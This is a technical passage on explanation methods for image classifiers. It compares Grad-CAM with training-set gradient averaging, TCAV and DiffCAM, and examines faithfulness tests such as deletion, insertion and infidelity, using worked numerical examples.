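On ImageNet with VGG-16, Expected Grad-CAM had an infidelity of 4.99, compared with 8.12 for Grad-CAM. Infidelity measures the mismatch between attributions and the change in output when the input changes. Average sensitivity fell from 0.20 to 0.15. Grad-CAM++ also scored 0.15, and LayerCAM, another variant, did slightly better at 0.14. The faithfulness result for pixel flipping is unclear, because the results table marks lower values as better and Expected Grad-CAM has the highest value of ten methods, but Buono and colleagues count this result in its favour.

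## Averaging gradients over the whole training set

Unlike Expected Grad-CAM, training-set averaging uses the same channel weights for every image. These weights are the average of Grad-CAM's channel weights over all training images, computed once. The gradient at the image being explained therefore does not affect its map.

### One weight vector for every map

Write $\alpha^c_k(x_n)$ for the weight that Grad-CAM gives channel $k$ in training image $x_n$. With $N$ training images, the averaged weight is

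$$\bar\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \alpha^c_k(x_n)$$

and the score of a position with feature vector $v$ is $\bar\alpha^c \cdot v$. Here is an example with three training images and two channels. The last column shows the score of the feature vector (3, 1) under each set of weights.

| Weights from | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Score of (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 2 | −1 | 5 |
| Image 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
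| Image 3 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Average | 1 | −1 | 2 |

Grad-CAM would score this vector at 5 in the first image and at −2 in the third. Training-set averaging scores it at 2 in every image, including new ones.

The method avoids the difficulties that harmonization has with many channels because it does not group similar vectors, so no vector can fall into an empty cube. For a layer with 512 channels and a classifier with 1,000 classes, there are 512,000 weights in total. Processing a new image takes one forward pass and no gradient computation. A sample of the training set is enough to estimate the weights, because with 1,000 randomly chosen images the standard error is only about 3% of the standard deviation across images.

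Averaging over all images can give a very different result from averaging only over images of the class $c$. The earlier head computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(w + b - 3)$ from a wheel $w$ and a car body $b$. Suppose the training set has 90 street scenes, 10 kitchens with a wheeled trolley and 900 beaches with neither wheels nor cars. The derivative with respect to $w$ is 1 in the street scenes and 0 in all other images.

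| Images in the average | Weight of the wheel | Score of a wheel with activation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| The 100 with a wheel | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| The 90 of class "car" | 1 | 2 |

The middle row is harmonized Grad-CAM. The beaches change the heatmap because they shrink some channels' weights more than others. Shrinking every weight equally would leave the heatmap looking the same. Suppose the logit also contains the term $0.5a$, where $a$ is the activation for asphalt. Asphalt then has a weight of 0.5 in every row, which is more than the wheel's weight in the average over all images but half the wheel's weight in the average over cars.

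The class average seems better when most images are unrelated to the class, but it is vulnerable to saturation. If most pictures of cars contain more than enough evidence for the head, the derivatives on those pictures are close to zero, and so are the averaged weights.

The choice of images to average over must depend on the class that the map explains, not on the class of the input image. If a map for "cat" used one set of weights for photographs of cats and another for photographs of dogs, the method would again be inconsistent.

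### Proof of consistency

A method is consistent if there is one function $g$ that turns every feature vector into its attribution. For training-set averaging this function is

$$g(v) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\bar\alpha^c \cdot v)$$

The weights $\bar\alpha^c$ are the same for every image and position, so the attribution at position $p$ of image $n$ is $g(v_{n,p})$, and equal feature vectors get equal attribution. As with Grad-CAM, the proof applies to the raw scores, not to maps each rescaled by its own maximum.

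The proof would work for any fixed vector, even a random one, so it doesn't show that the averaged weights describe the network.

Because $g$ is so simple, it also can't jump. For any two feature vectors $v$ and $v'$,

$$|g(v) - g(v')| \le \lVert \bar\alpha^c \rVert \, \lVert v - v' \rVert$$

so similar feature vectors get similar scores, which consistency alone does not guarantee. The price is that $g$ has to be linear before the ReLU. A harmonized table can give a medium activation a higher score than either a weak or a strong one, but one weight vector cannot.

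A variant of the method could average the derivatives separately for each position, following HiResCAM. Equal vectors would then get equal scores only if they were at the same grid position. This would not be useful for photographs, where an object can appear anywhere, but it might suit aligned medical scans.

### What has been tested

No published work appears to test training-set averaging directly. The closest work is on harmonization, which averages finished attributions instead of gradients. In that work, Stomberg and colleagues found that Grad-CAM's positive and negative scores were clearly separated before any averaging. The channel weights must have pointed in similar directions in most images, so replacing them with their average would probably have changed little on that network.

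Another related method averages whole heatmaps. *Identifying Autism-Related Neurobiomarkers Using Hybrid Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes a three-dimensional network that separates brain scans of autistic people from those of a control group. The study computed a Grad-CAM map for each person, normalized it, averaged the maps within each group and subtracted the control average from the autism average. The averages show where the heat tends to fall in each group, but they are meaningful only if a given position shows the same part of the brain in everyone. Averaging doesn't make the individual maps consistent, because each still has its own channel weights. Because the maps are normalized, a person for whom the network found weak evidence also counts as much as one for whom it found strong evidence.

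Networks with global average pooling and a linear head provide indirect evidence. When the map explains a logit, averaging the gradients at their last layer changes nothing, so any test of Grad-CAM on that layer also tests training-set averaging. The same is true of Farvardin and Chapman's network, whose gradients are constant by design. Tests are still missing for networks such as VGG-16, where the Grad-CAM weights vary between images.

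### What the average gradient estimates

With a linear head, the gradient of a class score with respect to the final feature maps is the same for every image, so a single image gives the exact training-set average. The equivalence with CAM that Selvaraju and colleagues proved implies this.

For other heads, a result from statistics gives the average a meaning. Stein's lemma, named after the statistician Charles Stein, concerns a function $f$ of a normally distributed (Gaussian) variable $F$ with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. It says that

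$$\mathbb{E}[f'(F)] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(F, f(F))}{\sigma^2}$$

The right-hand side is the slope of the straight line that fits $f$ best by least squares. The average slope of a curve is therefore the slope of its best linear fit. The proof takes one line of calculus. The normal density $\varphi$ has the derivative $\varphi'(t) = -\frac{t-\mu}{\sigma^2}\varphi(t)$, so integration by parts gives

$$\int f'(t)\,\varphi(t)\,dt = -\int f(t)\,\varphi'(t)\,dt = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\int (t-\mu)\, f(t)\,\varphi(t)\,dt$$

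and the last integral is the covariance. The lemma tolerates the kinks of ReLU networks. For example, if $F$ has mean 0 and variance 1 and $f$ is ReLU, the derivative is 1 half of the time and 0 otherwise, so its average is 0.5. The best linear fit also has a slope of 0.5.

With many features, the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ takes the place of the variance:

$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla f(F)] = \Sigma^{-1}\,\mathrm{Cov}(F, f(F))$$

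These are the coefficients of a linear regression of the head's output on all its inputs. If the inputs were Gaussian, training-set averaging would replace the head with its best linear approximation over the whole training set and make a CAM-like map from that approximation.

Activations after a ReLU are not Gaussian. They are never negative, and many are exactly zero in most images. Let a feature $F$ be either 0 or 3, and let the head compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(F - 1)$. The output is 0 without the feature and 2 with it, so the best linear fit has a slope of 2/3 however often the feature occurs. The average gradient depends on the frequency:

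| Images with the feature | Average gradient | Score from the average gradient | Score from the best linear fit | Drop in output if the feature is removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.3 | 2 | 2 |

Averaging greatly understates the importance of a rare feature because the gradient is zero in all the images without it. Stein's lemma is therefore only a guide to what the average means in a real network.

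Given this example, one could fit the regression directly instead of averaging gradients. Regression would also give one fixed weight vector, and its $R^2$ would measure how much of the variation in the logit a linear function can explain. But regression can't easily separate the effects of features that nearly always occur together. If wheels and headlights appear in the same pictures, it is hard to tell from the data which of them raised the logit, whereas the derivatives measure the head's response to each one separately.

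### Gaussian noise around one image

Stein's lemma fits SmoothGrad much better, because the noise that SmoothGrad adds really is Gaussian. With many noisy copies, the smoothed gradient approaches the slope of the best linear fit to the network over the cloud of copies around the image. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation*, describe the same limit as a convolution. With $G$ for the gradient and $p$ for the density of the noise, it is

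$$\int G(x + \varepsilon)\, p(\varepsilon)\, d\varepsilon$$

Training-set averaging has a similar form, with the distribution $q$ of the training images in place of the noise:

$$\int G(x')\, q(x')\, dx'$$

The image $x$ appears in the SmoothGrad integral and not in the training-set one, which is why only training-set averaging is consistent.

Training-set averaging takes all its gradients at real images, so it also avoids a problem that Zhou and colleagues found with adding noise. The noise can push a pixel beyond the darkest or brightest value that any image contains. On 1,000 ImageNet images with the recommended noise level of 20%, 12.62% of pixel values fell outside this range, and every image had some. They argue that gradients at such inputs leave noise in the map that averaging more noisy copies won't remove. Their method, AdaptGrad, adds less noise to pixels that are already close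 to black or white. In a simulation with evenly spread pixel values, it lowered the expected share outside the range from 16% to 1.4%.

### What a fixed weight gets wrong

In the earlier two-image example, $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(F_1 + F_2 - 1)$, the unit is on in image A and off in image B, so both features have a derivative of 1 in A and 0 in B. Averaging produces a single weight vector with 0.5 for each feature, which doesn't match the derivatives in either image.

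| Image | Feature | Activation | Score from the image's own gradient | Score from the averaged gradient | Drop in $y$ if the feature is set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $F_1$ | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| A | $F_2$ | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.7 |
| B | $F_1$ | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| B | $F_2$ | 0.1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |

Averaging makes the saliency map consistent across the two images but less accurate in both. The averaged gradient for $F_1$ is 0.4 in each image, which is 0.3 too low in A and 0.4 too high in B, where the feature has no effect. The per-sample gradient is off by 0.1 in A and correct in B.

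As in the example of the wheels in the street and the kitchen, no other consistent score would have a smaller total error, so choosing a different weight would not reduce it.

The weight of 0.4 summarizes the two images together quite well, since removing $F_1$ lowers the output by 0.35 on average. But a heatmap is meant to explain a single image, and a user looking at the map of image B couldn't tell that the wheel or patch of fur it highlights had no effect on the output there. Reporting the standard deviation of each channel's weight over the training set would warn the user of this problem. In this example the standard deviation is 0.5, which is larger than the weight itself.

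### Gradients that cancel

An average can also be zero when every gradient behind it is large. Suppose the head computes the difference between two features regardless of its sign:

$$y = |F_1 - F_2| = \mathrm{ReLU}(F_1 - F_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(F_2 - F_1)$$

Two ReLU units are enough for this. A network might learn such a head to detect that one lung looks different from the other in a chest scan. Consider an image with each sign:

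| Image | $F_1$ | $F_2$ | $y$ | Gradient | Drop if $F_1$ is set to 0 | Drop if $F_2$ is set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | (1, −1) | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| D | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 | (−1, 1) | −0.2 | 0.5 |

The average gradient is (0, 0), so the averaged map is blank for every image, even though the output depends only on these two features. A larger training set would not help if both signs are equally common. Averaging within a class would not help either, because C and D have the same output and presumably belong to the same class.

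If 60% of the images are like C and 40% like D, the averaged weights are (0.2, −0.2). The map is then no longer blank, but for images like D both weights have the wrong sign.

The best linear fit fails in the same way. If $F_1$ and $F_2$ are independent Gaussian features with equal means and variances, the best linear predictor of $|F_1 - F_2|$ is a constant. An $R^2$ of 0 would at least show that the regression had failed, but a blank averaged map looks the same as the map of a network that ignores both features.

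### The average gradient outer product

To avoid cancellation, one can average a quantity that keeps its size when the gradient changes sign. The average gradient outer product, which Radhakrishnan and colleagues use to study what features neural networks learn, multiplies each gradient by itself before averaging:

$$M = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \nabla f(x_n)\, \nabla f(x_n)^{\top}$$

Each entry of this matrix is the average product of two derivatives. In the example with images C and D, the gradients (1, −1) and (−1, 1) have the same outer product, so

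$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The diagonal of $M$ contains the mean squared derivative of the output with respect to each feature. Both entries are 1, so both features matter. The −1 off the diagonal shows that the derivatives have opposite signs. The eigenvector (1, −1) has eigenvalue 2 and the eigenvector (1, 1) has eigenvalue 0, which correctly indicates that this head's output responds to the difference between the features and not to raising both equally.

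The outer product is closely related to the plain average. If $\bar g$ is the average gradient,

$$M = \bar g\, \bar g^{\top} + \mathrm{Cov}(\nabla f)$$

so $M$ adds back the variation between images that averaging removes. In images C and D, $\bar g$ is zero and the variation is all there is. In images A and B, every entry of $M$ is 0.5, half of it from the average gradient and half from the variation.

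$M$ does not preserve the gradient's overall sign. The function $F_1 - F_2$ has a gradient of (1, −1) everywhere, and $F_2 - F_1$ and $|F_1 - F_2|$ have the same matrix because their gradients differ from this at most in sign. A user can learn from $M$ that a network relies on stripes to score "zebra", but not whether stripes raise or lower the score.

One could still make a consistent heatmap from the matrix by giving each feature vector the score

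$$v^{\top} M v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \big(\nabla f(x_n) \cdot v\big)^2$$

This is the mean square of the scores the vector would get from the gradients of all the training images. In the example, the vector (2, 0) scores 4 and the vector (1, 1) scores 0. Such a score can't be negative, so evidence for and against a class would have the same colour. For 512 channels, the matrix also has 262,144 entries per class, compared with 512 averaged weights.

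### Counting positive derivatives

Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), a method by Kim and colleagues, keeps the sign of each derivative and discards its size. It asks how a human concept, such as "striped", affects a class. Bai, Ravikumar and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Gradient*, summarize how this works. A vector $u$ in some layer of the network represents the concept, usually found by training a linear classifier to separate examples of the concept from other images. The sensitivity of image $x_n$ to the concept is the derivative of the class score in that direction:

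$$S_n = \nabla f(x_n) \cdot \frac{u}{\lVert u \rVert}$$

The TCAV score is the fraction of a class's images for which $S_n$ is positive. If stripes raise the model's score for "zebra" in 95 of 100 zebra images, the TCAV score is 0.95.

TCAV and training-set averaging both use the gradient for each image, but TCAV counts the images with positive $S_n$, while training-set averaging takes the mean of the gradients. The mean of $S_n$ over the images is $\bar g \cdot u/\lVert u \rVert$. If both methods use gradients with respect to the pooled features, this is, up to a constant, the score that training-set averaging gives a unit feature vector in the direction of the concept.

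Counting the images with positive sensitivity prevents a few large derivatives from cancelling many small ones. Suppose the sensitivity is 0.01 in nine images and −10 in the tenth. The mean is −0.99, which is negative only because of the tenth image, while the TCAV score is 0.9. Whether the score is better than the mean depends on the question, because the concept hardly matters in the nine images that make the score high.

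The results for single features, taking $F_1$ itself as the concept, show what each summary can distinguish:

| Head | Images | Average gradient for $F_1$ | Mean squared derivative for $F_1$ | TCAV score for $F_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(F_1 + F_2 - 1)$ | A, B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $\lvert F_1 - F_2 \rvert$ | C, D | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| $F_1 - F_2$ | C, D | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A TCAV score of 0.5 can mean that the feature helps in half the images and either does nothing or hurts in the rest. A direction that produces only noise in the network's response would also score about 0.5. TCAV therefore doesn't really solve the problem of cancellation for a balanced case like C and D. It also gives one number per concept and class, so it produces no heatmap.

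Bai and colleagues raise two further problems that apply to averaged gradients. One is that the measured sensitivity depends on how the hidden layer is scaled. Take the function $y = 0.1x_0 + x_1$ and a hidden layer with $h_0 = 0.01x_0$ and $h_1 = x_1$. The derivatives with respect to the hidden layer are 10 and 1, so the measured sensitivity is 10 for $x_0$ and 1 for $x_1$, although a unit change in $x_1$ changes $y$ ten times as much. Dividing by $\lVert u \rVert^2$ instead of $\lVert u \rVert$ corrects this, though they found that the choice made little difference in trained networks. Averaged weights also depend on scaling, so one shouldn't rank channels by their weights alone. The heatmap is unaffected because it multiplies each weight by its activation, which cancels the scaling ($10h_0 = 0.1x_0$).

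The other problem is that TCAV assumes a concept corresponds to one fixed direction. Bai and colleagues replace $u$ with the gradient of a nonlinear model of the concept, computed separately at each image. They keep the same idea of sensitivity, and the change raised their best retrieval score (recall@30) by 6% and the average over layers by 30%. This shows that fixing the concept's direction while the network's gradient varies, as TCAV does, can reduce accuracy. It doesn't show how much accuracy is lost in training-set averaging, which fixes the gradient and lets the feature vector vary.

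### Weights from a reference group

Another way to use other images is to compare features directly, without gradients. *DiffCAM* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) chooses the channel weights that best separate the image from a group of reference images. The paper gives the example of a test that students pass or fail based on their reading and writing scores. Writing matters more to the classifier's result, so a gradient-based explanation attributes every failure to writing. But a student who writes as well as those who passed and reads much worse would attribute the failure to reading.

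Let $z$ be the image's feature vector after pooling, $\hat z_i$ those of the reference images and $\hat\mu$ their mean. DiffCAM looks for the direction $w$ in which the image is far from the reference mean while the reference images are close to each other. It maximizes

$$J(w) = \frac{(w \cdot z - w \cdot \hat\mu)^2}{\sum_i (w \cdot \hat z_i - w \cdot \hat\mu)^2}$$

and the solution is

$$w^* = S_v^{-1}(z - \hat\mu), \qquad S_v = \sum_i (\hat z_i - \hat\mu)(\hat z_i - \hat\mu)^{\top}$$

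The map is then the sum of the feature maps weighted by $w^*$, as in CAM. For example, suppose students who passed have mean scores of 7 in reading and 6 in writing, and $S_v$ is diagonal with entries 8 and 4. A student who scores 3 in reading and 6 in writing gets the weights $(3-7)/8 = -0.5$ and $(6-6)/4 = 0$, so reading has all the weight. A student who scores 7 and 2 gets the weights 0 and −1.

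DiffCAM lacks cross-sample consistency because its weights depend on $z$. The same patch of fur can get different scores in two images because the rest of the images differ. Li and colleagues assume a linear classifier on top of the features. With such a classifier, Grad-CAM's weights do not vary between images, so DiffCAM introduces an inconsistency that Grad-CAM does not have.

In return, researchers can use it to answer questions that they can't answer with a fixed weight vector. Li and colleagues used handwritten zeros as the reference group to explain why certain zeros looked unusual. The network had mistaken most of these for sixes, and the maps highlighted breaks in the loops and stray curves. If the reference group is a different class, the map shows what sets the image apart from that class.

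DiffCAM also does not use the final layer. Li and colleagues present this as an advantage because the method works for networks without a classifier. In a network with a classifier, though, changing the final layer's weights would not change the map for the same reference group. DiffCAM shows how an image is unusual in the network's feature space, which may not be what determined the network's classification.

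They tested object localization on 500 ImageNet images, measuring the overlap between the map and the box around the object (intersection over union) and the area under the precision-recall curve:

| Network | Measure | Grad-CAM | LayerCAM | DiffCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Overlap | 0.528 | 0.535 | 0.534 |
| ResNet-50 | Precision-recall area | 0.727 | 0.738 | 0.741 |
| Inception-v3 | Overlap | 0.524 | 0.583 | 0.583 |
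| Inception-v3 | Precision-recall area | 0.726 | 0.792 | 0.794 |

Both networks have global average pooling and a linear head, so Grad-CAM at the last layer uses one weight vector per class for all images. LayerCAM does too, but it weights each activation by its own derivative and sets negative derivatives to zero. LayerCAM and DiffCAM performed about equally well, so tailoring the weights to each image, as DiffCAM does, brought no clear gain in localization over a fixed vector without negative weights.

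On chest X-rays, by contrast, tailored weights helped slightly and dropping the negative weights made the results worse. For pneumonia, the area under the precision-recall curve was 0.492 for DiffCAM, 0.467 for Grad-CAM and 0.366 for LayerCAM.

For ImageNet, Li and colleagues used the 100 most similar class averages as the reference group for each image. ResNet-50 has 2,048 channels, but 100 vectors vary in at most 99 directions around their mean. If $S_v$ comes from those 100 vectors alone, it is invertible only after adding a small constant $\lambda$ to its diagonal, as DiffCAM does. The map is then sensitive to the choice of $\lambda$, because the weights in the directions where the vectors don't vary are $(z - \hat\mu)/\lambda$ and can dominate the map when $\lambda$ is small.

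DiffCAM would become consistent if one averaged its weights over all images of a class and kept the reference group fixed. Because the formula is linear in $z$, the average is

$$\bar w^c = S_v^{-1}(\mu_c - \hat\mu)$$

where $\mu_c$ is the mean feature vector of the class. Statisticians know this direction from Fisher's linear discriminant, a classical method for separating two groups. It is one fixed vector per class, so the proof for training-set averaging applies unchanged. Opposite gradients can't cancel in it because it contains none, but for the same reason it could highlight a feature that the classifier ignores.

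## Whether averaged maps are more faithful to the model

To find out whether averaging makes maps more faithful, we have to measure how well they agree with what the model computes. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) describes the idea behind the usual tests, which is that changing the parts of an input that a map marks as important should change the output a lot, while changing the other parts should change it very little.

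### Deletion and insertion

The deletion test starts with the full image and replaces pixels with a neutral value such as black, beginning with the highest-scoring pixels in the map. Plotting the class probability after each step gives a curve. If the highest-scoring pixels matter to the model, the curve falls early, so a small area under it is a good result. The insertion test starts with a blank or blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order, so a large area under the curve is a good result.

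Suppose an image has four regions. Deleting them in one map's order lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, which gives an area of 0.31. Another map's order gives 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, with an area of 0.59, so the first map is better.

Both tests use only the order of the scores. Cubing every score in a positive heatmap makes it look very different but leaves both areas the same. So the tests can't detect that an averaged map gives a feature twice the weight it should, unless the error changes the order.

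The value used to replace the removed features also affects the result. An image full of black squares is unlike any training image, so the probability may fall because the network handles such images poorly. A procedure called ROAR avoids this by removing the features from the training images as well and retraining, but it then tests a different network.

Deletion and insertion also usually track the probability, which is a problem for maps that explain a logit. In the earlier dog and wolf example, fur raises both logits equally. If "wolf" is the only serious rival, removing the fur doesn't change the probability of "dog", so a map that correctly marks fur as important for the logit gets a poor deletion score.

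### Faithfulness correlation and infidelity

Other tests use the sizes of the scores. For faithfulness correlation, Bhatt and colleagues draw random sets $S$ of features, all of the same size, and set each one to a baseline value. They then correlate the total score of a set with the drop in output:

$$\mathrm{corr}_S\Big(\sum_{i \in S} a_i,\; f(x) - f(x_{\setminus S})\Big)$$

Here $a_i$ is the score of feature $i$, and $x_{\setminus S}$ is the input after the replacement. The baseline might be the training mean or an input whose output is close to zero, and the result can depend on this choice.

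Because every removed set has the same size, the correlation also can't detect a constant added to every score. Suppose three features contribute 3, 2 and 1 to a logit. Removing them in pairs lowers the logit by 5, 4 or 3, and the pairs' total scores have a correlation of 1 with these drops if the scores are correct. Scores of 13, 12 and 11 also give a correlation of 1 because every pair's total rises by 20, even though the resulting map would look almost uniform.

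Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues introduced, measures the squared difference between the predicted and the actual drop:

$$\mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(I \cdot \phi - (f(x) - f(x - I))\big)^2\Big]$$

$I$ is the amount removed from each feature, and $\phi$ holds a score per unit of each feature, such as a gradient. Lower values are better.

Infidelity depends heavily on which features the test removes. The head $\mathrm{ReLU}(F_1 + F_2 - 1)$ again serves as an example, with activations of 0.8 and 0.9 in image A and 0.8 and 0.1 in image B. The images' own gradients are (1, 1) and (0, 0), and the averaged gradient is (0.5, 0.5). The table gives the infidelity under two tests. The first sets one feature at a time to zero, and the second also includes setting both to zero together. Within each test, all removals are equally likely.

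| Weights | Removals | Image A | Image B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own gradient | One at a time | 0.025 | 0 | 0.013 |
| Averaged gradient | One at a time | 0.076 | 0.081 | 0.079 |
| Half the own gradient | One at a time | 0.076 | 0 | 0.038 |
| Own gradient | Also both together | 0.350 | 0 | 0.175 |
| Averaged gradient | Also both together | 0.058 | 0.122 | 0.090 |
| Half the own gradient | Also both together | 0.058 | 0 | 0.029 |

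An image's own gradient is far better than the averaged one when features are removed singly, but the averaged gradient appears about twice as good once joint removals are included. This is because removing both features in image A lowers the output by only 0.7, while the own-gradient scores add up to 1.7. The averaged scores add up to 0.85, which happens to be closer.

Halving each image's own gradient gives the same benefit in image A without the false scores in image B, and it does better than the averaged gradient under both sets of removals. So the averaged gradient's apparent advantage comes only from its smaller scores. A fair comparison should first multiply each method's scores by the constant that works best for that method.

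### Tests that rank the same maps differently

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Sufficiency is the drop in probability when only the marked features remain, and a smaller drop is better. Comprehensiveness is the drop when the marked features are removed, and a larger drop is better.

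Suppose a network gives a photograph a probability of 1 for "car", and two explanations mark different parts:

| Marked part | Probability with only this part | Probability without it | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Wheels | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.2 |

The body scores higher on sufficiency because it is nearly enough for the prediction by itself, but the wheels score higher on comprehensiveness because the rest of the car can make up for a missing body more easily than for missing wheels. Insertion and deletion can conflict for the same reason, since insertion resembles sufficiency and deletion resembles comprehensiveness.

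Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the general definition of faithfulness does not settle what an explanation claims, which comparisons are relevant to that claim, or how to combine the results. The explanation's intended use should guide these decisions.

Whether an averaged map is faithful depends on which claim it is used to make. In the example with images A and B, the averaged score for $F_1$ is wrong as a claim about either image but nearly right as a claim about the average effect. All the tests above check the claim about a single image. Bhatt and colleagues mention feature importance across a whole dataset as a separate problem and leave it to future work.

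*Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) defines faithfulness by consistency and sufficiency, but this definition does not support cross-sample consistency. Its consistency means that inputs with the same explanation should get the same prediction. If the explanation is "it has wheels" for both the street and the kitchen with the trolley, it fails this requirement, because it treats the wheels alike in both images while the network predicts "car" only for the street.

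### Localization is a different property

Localization is the overlap between a map and a region a person has drawn, such as the outline of a tumour. A faithful map can have poor localization, as in the earlier example of a model that recognises a train by its tracks.

Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, tested this distinction on brain scans in October 2026. They trained ResNet-50 networks to tell three types of tumour apart, using 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients. Some networks had ordinary training and others had Contrastive Grad-CAM Consistency (CGC), the training method of Pillai and colleagues. In each of five rounds, they tested the networks on patients whose scans they had not used for training. These are the averages:

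| Measure | Better if | Ordinary training | CGC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification accuracy | Higher | 93.63% | 94.87% |
| Maps with their highest point in the tumour | Higher | 27.24% | 36.02% |
| Share of the heat in the tumour | Higher | 11.17% | 18.01% |
| Insertion | Higher | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion | Lower | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Removal of whole regions (IROF) | Higher | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Both localization scores improved with CGC. Among the faithfulness tests, CGC scored better on insertion, ordinary training scored better on deletion, and IROF showed no difference. The differences in insertion and deletion were no larger than the spread between the five rounds, which was 0.06 to 0.07.

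One reason to distrust localization on this dataset is that, according to Akter and colleagues, earlier work had predicted the tumour type from parts of these scans outside the tumour. For pituitary tumours, both kinds of network had an accuracy above 94%, but fewer than 13% of their maps had their highest point in the tumour. Those maps may be poor, or they may correctly show that the networks rely on other tissue.

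Even the faithfulness results are hard to interpret, because they come from different networks. If CGC makes a network less sensitive to missing pixels, its deletion curve will fall later regardless of how good the map is. Comparing averaged and ordinary maps would avoid this problem, because both come from the same network.

The study is relevant to averaging only by analogy, because it used Grad-CAM computed from the logit at the last stage of a ResNet-50, where averaging over the training set changes nothing. Its general warning still applies to harmonization, because the 12% gain that Stomberg and colleagues report is in localization.

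### Why agreement between methods is weak evidence

Like the 12% gain, the 0.18 rise in correlation between methods comes from averaging across images directly. A simple model shows how agreement can rise without any gain in faithfulness.

Suppose two methods produce maps that share a signal with a variance of 1, and each adds independent noise with a variance of 1. The covariance between the maps is 1 and each has a total variance of 2, so their correlation is 1/2. Now average each method's scores over $n$ similar feature vectors from different images. If the signal is the same for all of them, it keeps its variance and the noise variance falls to $1/n$, so the correlation becomes

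$$\frac{1}{1 + 1/n}$$

For ten vectors this is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. The calculation doesn't require the shared signal to be true. The signal could be a bias that both methods have, such as giving high scores to any strong activation.

The table shows how well each map correlates with the features' real effects when the signal comes from different sources. In every row, the signal has a variance of 1 and its components are independent. In the last row, the effects vary from image to image because of context, and both methods detect this variation.

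| Shared signal | Agreement before | Agreement after | Correlation with real effects before | Correlation with real effects after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only real effects, equal in all images | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| Half real effects, half bias | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Only bias | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0 | 0 |
| Only real effects, three quarters of the variance from context | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.50 |

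Agreement alone can't distinguish the first three rows. In the last row, agreement rises while the maps get worse, because averaging removes most of the context effects along with the noise.

The first two rows offer an argument for harmonization. If at least part of the shared signal reflects the model and does not depend on context, removing noise makes both maps more faithful to the model. Methods with different designs are also unlikely to share only bias. The argument is good for very noisy methods such as pixel gradients, but weaker for Grad-CAM, whose scores were already well aligned with the feature vectors before averaging.

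The size of the gain also suggests that noise did not cause all of the disagreement between the methods. Averaging over groups as large as those in the 2023 setup would remove almost all independent noise, so if that noise were the only cause, the correlation would approach 1. A rise of 0.18 would bring the correlation close to 1 only if it started at about 0.8. Either the methods already agreed well before averaging, or much of their disagreement was systematic.

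The third direct test of averaging over different inputs, that of the nearest-neighbour method AVA, did not compare faithfulness.

### Stability against fidelity under smoothing

SmoothGrad, an analogous method, averages gradients over noisy copies of one image. Ye and Farnia (2024), in *On the Trade-Off between Stability and Fidelity of Gaussian-Smoothed Saliency Maps*, study how increasing the noise affects the maps' stability and fidelity. They define stability as the similarity between maps from networks trained on different samples of the same data, and fidelity as closeness to the map without smoothing.

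They prove that an upper limit on the instability falls towards zero as the noise level $\sigma$ grows. For the fidelity error, the limit grows with the noise:

$$\text{fidelity error} \le \Lambda\, \sigma \sqrt{m}$$

where $m$ is the number of input values and $\Lambda$ depends on the sizes of the network's weights. A growing upper limit does not prove that the error itself grows, but in their experiments on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 it rose steadily with the noise.

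In one experiment, they trained two ResNet-50 networks on separate sets of 500,000 ImageNet images and compared the networks' maps of the same test images. They set the noise to 15% of the range of pixel values and averaged over 100 noisy copies. Similarity is an index of how alike two maps look, and overlap is the intersection divided by the union of the two maps' sets of 500 highest-scoring pixels.

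| Method | Similarity, plain | Similarity, smoothed | Overlap, plain | Overlap, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel gradient | 0.163 | 0.227 | 0.061 | 0.122 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.270 | 0.326 | 0.085 | 0.163 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.872 | 0.846 | 0.110 | 0.158 |

Smoothing doubled the overlap for pixel gradients, but it remained low. For Grad-CAM, the similarity fell slightly while the overlap rose, so even the improvement in stability depended on the measure.

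The trade-off would apply to averaging across images almost by definition, because if fidelity means closeness to the map from the image's own gradient, any average that changes the map must reduce it. But the averaged map isn't necessarily less faithful as measured by the removal tests, since the original gradient may be misleading. In the earlier pair of images near the ReLU's switching point, smoothing lowers the weight of $F_1$ from 1 to 0.52 in the first image. This is a loss of fidelity by Ye and Farnia's measure, but it brings the score closer to the feature's actual effect, which is almost zero. In the second image, the original weight of 0 was correct, so smoothing makes the score worse.

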